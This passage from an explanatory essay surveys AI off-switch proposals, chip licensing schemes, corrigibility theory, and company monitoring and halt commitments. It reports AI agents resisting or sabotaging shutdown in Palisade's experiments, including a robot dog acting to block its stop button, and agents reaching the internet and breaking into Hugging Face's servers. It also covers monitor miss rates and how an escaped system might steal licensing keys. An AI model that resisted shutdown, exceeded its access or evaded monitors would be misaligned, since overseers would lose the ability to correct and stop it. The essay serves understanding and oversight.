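A medical system without access to bank accounts or its own training code has fewer ways to cause trouble. But Microsoft alone would decide when a system had become threatening, and it competes with companies that are building more general systems. Customers also tend to want general agents. A hospital may ask its diagnostic system to book appointments, order drugs and pay for them, and each added connection weakens the limit that made the system safer.

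Eric Schmidt has suggested a simpler trigger. In December 2024 he told ABC's *This Week* that once a system can improve itself, people need to think seriously about unplugging it, and that somebody should have a hand on the plug. This would apply to models in development, which most of the other proposals don't cover. But self-improvement arrives by degrees. By Amodei's broad definition, it had begun across the industry by September 2026, and the companies continued their work. A usable trigger would need a measurable threshold and a person with the authority to act on it.

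In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang describe another off-switch, held by rival states. They argue that if a government saw a competitor approaching AI dominance, it could sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, striking data centres. They expect the threat to deter reckless projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Sabotage doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but a government that misread what a rival was building could start a war. Schmidt no longer runs Google, but he invests in AI companies and was an early backer of Anthropic.

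Musk's most specific proposal is a chip inside each robot that would make the robot stop if anyone told it to, and that nobody could update over the internet. He described it in an interview with Chris Anderson of TED in April 2022. When Tesla announced its humanoid robot in August 2021, he had said people would be able to run away from it and most likely overpower it.

This control applies Nadella's principle in hardware, because it sits outside the software that might go wrong. A hacker who took over a thousand robots remotely could not remove it. But it works only for someone within earshot, and a burglar could use it to halt a robot guarding a house. It also cannot stop an AI agent that has no body. Tesla wants to sell these robots in large numbers, so it has a reason to reassure buyers. Musk's advice in July 2026 to leave the stop button alone suggests that he is less interested in off-switches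 for AI in general.

Salesforce already sells an off-switch, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it halts an agent and blocks the credentials that the agent needs to continue. Blocking credentials matters because an agent that has lost its connection to one program may still hold valid passwords for others. The company promises that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but the product can block only the credentials it manages. If the invoice agent had found a colleague's password in an old email, the manufacturer would have to cancel it separately.

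### Who could stop what

The proposals differ most in who would hold the switch.

| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | Does law compel it? | Does it reach models in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, 2026 | A model at work inside a company | An authorised person at that company | No, he asks for industry standards | No |
| Clark, 2026 | A developer's AI systems | The developer, with outside checks | Perhaps, he raises the question | Not specified |
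| Microsoft, 2023 | AI that controls critical infrastructure | The operator, with the data centre as a second layer | Yes | No |
| Suleyman, 2025 | Development of a system that might escape control | Microsoft | No | Yes |
| Schmidt, 2024 | A system that can improve itself | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Schmidt and co-authors, 2025 | A rival country's AI project | Another government | No, it rests on threats | Yes |
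| Musk, 2022 | One robot | Anyone within earshot | No | No |
| Salesforce, on sale in 2026 | A customer's agents | The customer | No | No |

Of these proposals, companies can adopt only Nadella's rules and Salesforce's product today, and both protect customers from agents already in use. The switches for models in training depend on a developer's promise, an undefined trigger or a hostile government. If Amodei and Pachocki are right that the most serious risks come from models that are helping to build their successors, the switches for models in training should be the more dependable ones, because a model may do that work for months before any customer sees it.

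### Gates: a switch is not enough

Bill Gates told NBC's *Meet the Press*, in an interview broadcast on 27 September, that "it's not enough to have a kill switch" and called the idea "kind of a weird thing". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that he was more immediately concerned about people using AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and Chen (2026) also reports, in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, that he sees bad actors with AI as the more present danger.

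Gates has become much more worried about AI since 2023, when he called the risks manageable. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he now describes AI as "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near" and estimates that in the wrong hands it could lead to a billion deaths. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity early in 2026, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane", according to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026). He wants governments to make safeguards mandatory, according to Eastern Eye's *Bill Gates Issues Stark AI Warning* (2026).

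He does not dismiss loss of control. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that his essay that August had listed systems that humans struggle to control among the dangers. His objection is about priorities, and on misuse he is largely right. If a terrorist asks a model how to make a pathogen more infectious and it answers, the model is doing what its user wants. The developer can close the account once it notices, but the terrorist keeps the answer. Useful safeguards have to work earlier. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers and check who its customers are, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what people buy.

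None of those safeguards would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no criminal was asking for help. Misuse and loss of control need different protection. An off-switch does little against bioterrorism, but that is no reason to go without one for agents that ignore their instructions. Gates said only that a switch was not enough, and Nadella would presumably agree, since his list includes six other rules.

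The two dangers overlap when an attacker takes over somebody else's agent. The thief with the forged bill is misusing AI, but the manufacturer sees an agent that has stopped doing its job and started moving money. The manufacturer can pause the agent before it knows whether the cause is a criminal or a fault in training. Nadella's decision to set alignment aside helps here, because the same access limits and off-switch apply in either case. They don't help in the same way when the terrorist runs an open-weights model at home, because the terrorist is then the person authorised to stop it.

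## Could an advanced AI system be switched off?

Most AI systems are easier to stop than a downloaded model, because a company runs them on machines it owns or rents. If a terrorist runs a downloaded model at home, nobody else can switch it off. To shut down a company's system, the people in charge still have to know where every copy is running, control those machines and act early enough. If the system is very capable, they may also need it not to interfere.

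### When people know where the system runs

A single agent is the easiest thing to stop. The manufacturer can end the program that runs its invoice agent and cancel the agent's logins. That is enough if the agent has no other logins and has not started a second agent somewhere else. Suspending the manufacturer's whole account has a wider effect, but a company that follows Nadella's advice to use models from several developers has several accounts to suspend.

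To withdraw a deployed model, the developer needs a complete list of the servers that run it, including those of cloud companies. A training run is easier to find because it uses so many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that developers may train a frontier model on more than 100,000 advanced chips. Halting a training run loses only the work done since the developer last saved its progress.

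This could change if developers learn to train large models on scattered machines. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody could stop a fully decentralised training run from one place, although it is unclear whether this method can produce models as capable as the most advanced ones.

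The operator of a data centre can cut its power or its network connection. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that either may be enough, and that local measures could deal with incidents like those so far. Cutting the network stops the system from reaching bank accounts or other companies' servers, but leaves it running so that investigators can examine it. Cutting the power stops the system completely, provided the operator also shuts off the backup batteries and generators.

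Neither measure affects a copy in another building. A model's weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. A developer can lose control of the file by publishing it, or because a thief steals it or an agent with access sends it elsewhere. Publication is the hardest of these to deal with. As Ansari notes, a developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open-weights model cannot even repair the copies already downloaded.

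### When copies have spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which an AI system has spread across the world's computers and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The buildings that house large computing centres might shield the machines inside from the pulse. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. People would also lose the electricity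 and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI system.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. One target would be the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are based in the United States. If all twelve switched their servers off, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies of the directory held by other computers had expired. But a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Even a complete shutdown would only stop the system from spreading. People would still have to find and delete each copy, without the internet to help them coordinate.

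The third measure is to use other AI programs to take up the computing power the first one needs, or to find and destroy its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two measures, but it is also highly speculative. A program that has to wait for human approval may be too slow to stop the first one, and a program that doesn't wait might itself become a threat.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is dependable, so governments should focus on prevention and plan together before a crisis. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because no country could apply them worldwide on its own. If many governments had agreed in advance to cut power in their own territory, they would have a better option than any of the three. Vermeer assumes that the AI system can survive without people to maintain its machines, which no existing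 system can do.

A large model runs well only on some computers, which makes a global shutdown somewhat less hopeless. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. If those chips had a built-in off-switch, people could stop a large model without knowing where it was.

### Chips that need permission to run

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calls its version of this idea an "operating license". In its report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), each data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that checks for a valid licence, which the chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The module would block the chip if it had no valid licence. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, told Knight for *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) that a licence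 could also depend on a model's score in a safety evaluation.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. He would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, and every block would go through the same steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
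3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The chip stops when it receives no signal, because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip that is offline in an unknown place. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

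The blocks take up little room. Petrie puts each one at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The time needed is a much bigger obstacle. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the security strong enough, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years before enough of the world's chips have it. If companies started now, enough chips would have it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Amodei forecast that a swarm that could take over the internet would exist by 2027 at the latest.

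It may be quicker to add a simple licence check by updating a chip's firmware, its basic built-in software. Petrie proposes this in an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), and estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain common security features. The update would be easier to defeat than purpose-built circuits, though an attacker might struggle to defeat it on thousands of chips. It could also cover chips that customers already own, which O'Gara and colleagues stress is important because manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips that have no such control.

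Most of these designs are meant to stop people from using smuggled or stolen chips. CNAS warns that commercial security features are generally not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. An AI system that has escaped control, by contrast, would need people to open up a chip with a laser, but it might be good at breaking into computers. Its obvious target would be the authoriser's secret key, because anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie would therefore require several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

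In an emergency, a bigger difficulty is how long each licence lasts. Petrie suggests days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down chips in legitimate use. But then a chip could also keep running for days after the authorities decided to stop it. If three-day licences expired at different times, the average chip would run for another day and a half after the authorities stopped renewing them. The agents in the July incident took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access. Mark Nitzberg suggests a signal every minute, which would be fast enough, but a brief fault at the authority could then stop every AI service that a hospital or power company used. Chip licences therefore seem better suited to enforcing a pause than to stopping an attack. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends them as a way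 for governments or international bodies to halt the development of AI that needs a lot of computing.

False alarms are another drawback. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that disable a chip when they detect tampering, and warn that even a low error rate would cause problems in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would have about 27 a day.

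Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that stopping a whole chip also stops every harmless program on it. They propose slowing the chip instead by restricting its access to memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the new circuits were tiny compared with the rest of the chip. An operator might be quicker to slow a chip than to shut it down, because doing so by mistake would do less harm. But the system would still be running, and at a fifth of the speed, 13 hours of computing would take 65. That gives people more time to respond only if they have noticed the problem, and Ma and colleagues leave detection to others.

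Ansari judges that off-switches built into chips are technically plausible but still lack a working prototype. The political problem may be harder, because whoever can withhold licences can switch off much of another country's AI, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also concludes that adoption, rather than engineering, is the main limit on such controls. CNAS is more hopeful because only a few allied countries make the most advanced chips, so a small group could require the controls. That advantage will shrink if other countries learn to make comparable chips, and Ansari thinks the opportunity is already narrowing.

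### Why would a machine resist?

Besides the obstacles of distance, time and other people, a capable AI system might itself try to stay on, even if it did not fear death. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, points out that even a goal as modest as bringing somebody coffee gives a system a reason to avoid being off, because it cannot bring the coffee if it isn't running. The invoice agent has the same reason to stay on. If its goal is to pay four hundred bills by six o'clock and somebody switches it off at five, some will go unpaid.

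A system may have a reason to resist being switched off but never act on it. To do so, it would have to know that somebody could switch it off, be able to interfere, and have learned in training to put its task above the wishes of the person at the switch. An ordinary payroll program meets none of these conditions, but an agent that reads its own instructions and controls a computer may meet the first two.

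Thornley, a philosopher, describes the designers' task as building an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. A design can easily meet some of these requirements and fail others. A machine that does nothing never resists shutdown, but it also doesn't do its job. One designed only to do its job may do it very well but resist when somebody tries to shut it down.

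### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, then all at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. It would then have a reason to leave its off-switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch is giving it useful information.

In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. The robot doesn't know U but has beliefs about it. It can carry out the plan at once, which is worth E[U], the average value of U given those beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off. If the human knows U and never errs, the plan goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], which is never less than either alternative.

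Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the good plan and blocks the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by letting the human keep control of the off-switch.

But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, a good plan goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad plan with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40%, that equals 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

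The robot's confidence that the plan is good matters just as much. In the table, the two possible values stay at +10 and −10, and only the robot's confidence changes.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
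| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot has a reason to wait only while its own estimate of the chance that its plan is bad is higher than the human's error rate. As a system learns more about what people want, it usually becomes more confident, so it has less reason to defer. That may be harmless if the system does know better than the human, but a system that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it would treat the human's attempt to stop it as a mistake.

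*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can cause this. In CIRL, the theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what people value by interacting with them. Suppose the programmers of an invoice robot forget to include the possibility that a bill is fraudulent. The robot is then certain that paying every bill is worth +10. When a clerk tries to stop a payment to a thief, the robot can only conclude that the clerk has made an error. The payment is really worth −10, but no evidence can correct the robot's estimate, because its beliefs don't allow for fraud. Carey argues for designs that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of the system works.

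Waiting also takes time. If the penalty for getting the human's attention is more than 4, the robot in the first example should act at once, even though the human never errs. Companies buy agents largely to avoid asking people about every step, so they would be under pressure to set that penalty high. The game still helps explain what makes deference rational, but it needs demanding assumptions.

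### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators see as a correction, even though a rational agent would normally have reasons to resist. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which defers because it expects the human to know better, a corrigible system should accept shutdown even when it is sure that the human is wrong.

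They looked for a way to write this into a system's goals. One candidate is utility indifference, which offsets what the system loses by shutting down. If finishing its task is worth 10 to the system and being off is worth 0, the designers add a reward of 10 that it receives only if somebody presses the button. The system then does equally well either way, so it has no reason to block the button or trick somebody into pressing it.

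But a system that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its off-switch also has no reason to maintain it. If repairing a broken switch lowered the system's utility by 1, it would do better to leave the switch broken. If it built another agent, it would have no reason to give that agent an off-switch. According to a LessWrong post on *utility indifference*, a system able to rewrite itself would not keep its shutdown function under one version of the approach. This matters especially for recursive self-improvement, since each generation would have to pass the disposition to allow shutdown on to the next.

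None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New paper* (2014), which described even this simple problem as "wide-open".

Corrigibility itself is also open to objection, because a system that accepts every correction will accept one from a thief who has seized the controls, or from a government that wants to use it against its citizens. Designers would have to specify whose corrections count, and the system would have to recognise those people reliably. This doesn't make corrigibility a bad aim, but the safety of a corrigible system depends on the people who control it.

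In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would offer shutdown as the reward for useful work. If such a system gained a dangerous ability, it might use that ability to switch itself off, which would alert its developers before it caused greater harm. One risk is that the system would manipulate or threaten people until they switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this, but a system with this goal could do a lot of damage if that were the quickest way to be shut down.

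These proposals all describe systems with a clearly defined goal. Training gives today's models many tendencies, and nobody writes down a value for U. Developers can train a model to accept shutdown, but they have to test whether the training worked.

### Do today's models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, began publishing such experiments in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and access to a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down if the model went on to the next problem. In the main version, the researchers also instructed the model to allow the shutdown. They counted the runs in which the model interfered with it.

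In the first tests, the researchers ran each model 100 times with an instruction to allow shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. When the researchers removed the instruction, all three OpenAI models interfered more often, and the other two did so occasionally.

Palisade followed this with *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the sabotage rate reached 97% in the worst case. Small changes in wording greatly affected the rate. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, even though the standing instructions given there are supposed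 to carry more weight than a user's request.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and found that the model was trying to finish what it treated as its main task. Palisade had told it both to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown, without explaining which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated in the instructions that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini no longer resisted.

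Their result is good evidence that those models had no strong drive to survive. It is less reassuring about whether an AI can be switched off, because Yudkowsky's argument requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, which is what Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in Gemini's reasoning. People who deploy agents also write unclear instructions all the time. The manufacturer might tell its invoice agent to pay every bill by six and to stop if a clerk asks, without considering that the two instructions could conflict.

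In early 2026 Palisade repeated the experiment with a robot dog controlled by a language model. The robot had a patrol to complete and a physical button that would shut it down. In some trials the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. The test shows that the behaviour can also occur when a model controls a physical machine, but it was a demonstration with one robot, and the researchers had given the model the means to interfere.

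Palisade's tests all gave models that kind of access, so the rates don't predict how often a well-protected off-switch would fail. The tests do support Nadella's argument for controls outside the model, since a model cannot sabotage a switch it cannot reach. A low rate is still a problem if an operator relies on the model's cooperation. At a rate of 1%, about 12 of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July tests would have resisted.

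The tests also do not suggest that a current model could hold out against people determined to stop it. Axios explains that today's systems would have to get much better at several things, including long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, before they could cause humanity to lose control. The July incident fits this assessment, because OpenAI was able to end the tests once its staff decided to.

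### Who presses the switch, and when?

It took OpenAI's staff weeks to make that decision. Vermeer told Hall that even where an off-switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use it. A company that shuts down a system loses income, lets down its customers and may fall behind its competitors. It gains nothing in return if the alarm was false, and if the shutdown did prevent a disaster, the company may find that hard to prove.

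Suppose a shutdown costs a company $5 million and a loss of control would cause $500 million of damage. If everyone's losses are counted, a shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of a loss of control exceeds 1%. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, because the rest would fall on other people, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance exceeds 10%. Making companies liable for more of the damage would narrow that gap, as would making shutdowns cheaper, for instance by giving customers another system to fall back on.

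Governments have a similar problem with rivals abroad. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could intervene to stop an AI that was out of control. Vance replied, "I don't know," and worried that China might carry on if the United States paused, according to Axios. That worry makes more sense for a pause than for an off-switch. A country that halts all its training may lose ground to a competitor, but it gains little by leaving an uncontrollable system running. In practice, officials might not know whether they were deciding on a pause or shutting down a system that was out of control.

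Rehearsal could help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies, too, must settle in advance how they will respond, and that without the right policies they "have no prayer". A company could decide, for example, to immediately stop any agent that reaches the internet without permission and investigate afterwards. The person on duty would then not have to decide during the incident whether to accept a certain loss of income to prevent a disaster that might not happen.

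No rule removes all the uncertainty, and Nitzberg pointed out to Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. An off-switch is most useful early, while the system is still in one place, but the evidence is also weakest then and an innocent explanation most plausible. If people wait for proof, the system may have copied itself or done the damage by the time they get it. But if they stop everything at each odd log entry, they will cause so many false alarms that colleagues start to ignore them. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alarm of 27 June, and by the time they had good evidence of an attack, Hugging Face had already shut the agents out.

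## What have AI companies done to be able to stop their own systems?

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym agents keep running because they saw no need to stop them. In August the company changed its procedure, and it now expects staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can show that the alarm is false.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI had already watched some of its models' work, mainly when staff used frontier models internally and during the largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. It did not watch every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that replaced this arrangement:

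1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. When a detector finds something worrying, it passes the case to more powerful AI investigators. These examine what the agent did, any reasoning they can see and the whole sequence of events, looking for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up the activity.
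4. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

So at most about an hour should pass between the first sign and the pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took many hours to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, OpenAI claims the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

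The claim is plausible, since the agents reached the internet three days before they ran anything on Hugging Face's machines. But OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, so the attack is an easy test for it. An earlier alarm might not have helped much, because staff let the run continue after the alarm in June. The new default matters more than the earlier warning. It still relies on the judgement of staff who know the downsides of a pause, and somebody who was sure in June that nothing was wrong might have considered themselves "conclusively" sure.

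OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would remove the second half-hour and the temptation to explain away an alarm. But a false alarm could then halt an expensive training run without anyone's agreement, which gives the company a reason to make the trigger less sensitive.

The detectors in the first step do not depend on what the model writes, so they partly address Pachocki's worry that models are writing out less of their reasoning. The system now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added a stricter rule on 7 August, when it determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Since then it has monitored all use of Astra that involves tools. The monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what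 the monitored models use. Because OpenAI is short of chips, committing that much computing power to monitoring is better evidence of commitment than a post on X.

The safeguard for customers' agents is weaker. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, the company reviews an agent's reasoning and actions without making the agent wait for the result. The monitor can stop the conversation, but by then the manufacturer's invoice agent may have paid the thief. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises customers to have a person approve consequential actions.

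### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI systems. The monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, delay a risky action and alert a person. According to Axios, the company has focused more on testing whether the monitors detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, were modest. The company designed 40 simulated attacks to be hard to spot and ran its monitoring on each of them ten times. The monitoring caught half of the attacks at least once, but only eight every time. It caught the other 12 between one and nine times. On a single try, an attack from this set therefore had between a 23% and a 47% chance of being caught, lower than the 50% caught at least once in ten tries. Anthropic has had most of a year to improve its monitoring since then. Outside testers have also found gaps in the monitoring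 at leading companies.

A monitor that misses half of attacks is still useful if an agent has to misbehave many times to do serious harm. It is much less useful against a single decisive action, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server.

### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic began admitting outside evaluators within a week of Amodei's September essay, starting with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. The evaluators are to test models and safeguards, observe models in training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees.

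Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Funding is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to omit certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

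It soon used that right. On 5 November, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster, which is a fair concern for anyone who wants the field to slow down. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust that the evidence supports those conclusions.

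The other assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. A company that promises to act when a model crosses a threshold has an interest in finding that the model is still some way short of it. Access to private data allowed METR, an outsider, to disagree in public.

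The disagreement also shows a weakness in any rule that depends on such lines. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it.

Anthropic describes a role in which evaluators watch, test and report, but don't have the power to shut a system down. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the scheme but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one. The claim "we can stop every copy of this model within ten minutes" would suit that method because a drill could prove it false.

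### The promises to halt

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

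This is the broadest promise to stop that the industry has made, and it applies regardless of what competitors do. Each company was to publish a safety framework that turned the promise into rules, but the frameworks differ a good deal in what would trigger a stop. The companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them, and a company that breaks the promise faces no penalty.

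| Company | Framework and version | What should happen, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Development halts if a model reaches the "Critical" level and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards. |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic delays development if it is leading the race and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. |
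| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Google holds back general release if a model reaches a critical capability level and the company's reviewers do not accept the case that it is safe. |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Development stops if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Development and deployment pause if Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. |
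| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | xAI temporarily shuts a system down completely if leaving it running would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe. |

Of these rules, only xAI's is clearly about switching off a system that is already running. However, xAI's test for loss of control is undemanding, because its framework allows a model to be released if it lies in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test.

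Meta's 2025 framework covers misuse for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but sets no threshold for a model that escapes control. This omission matters more for Meta than it would for the other companies, because Meta has published many of its models as open weights, and it can reliably stop such a model only before release.

Google DeepMind has thought harder about loss of control. Its framework covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but acknowledged that this would not be enough once a model could reason effectively in ways nobody could follow. Microsoft's framework includes advanced autonomy among the capabilities it tracks, so Suleyman's pledge to stop developing a system that threatened to escape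 is close to existing company policy. Neither the pledge nor the framework specifies how Microsoft would recognise such a threat.

OpenAI is the only company that has publicly faced its own stop condition. Once it determined that Astra might be at the Critical level, its framework called for a halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements and resumed the work that met them, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. By mid-November it was selling a model of the Astra line. The framework arguably worked, since development waited for the safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, decided when it had met them and bore the cost of any delay, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the requirements were sufficient or just convenient for the company.

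### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

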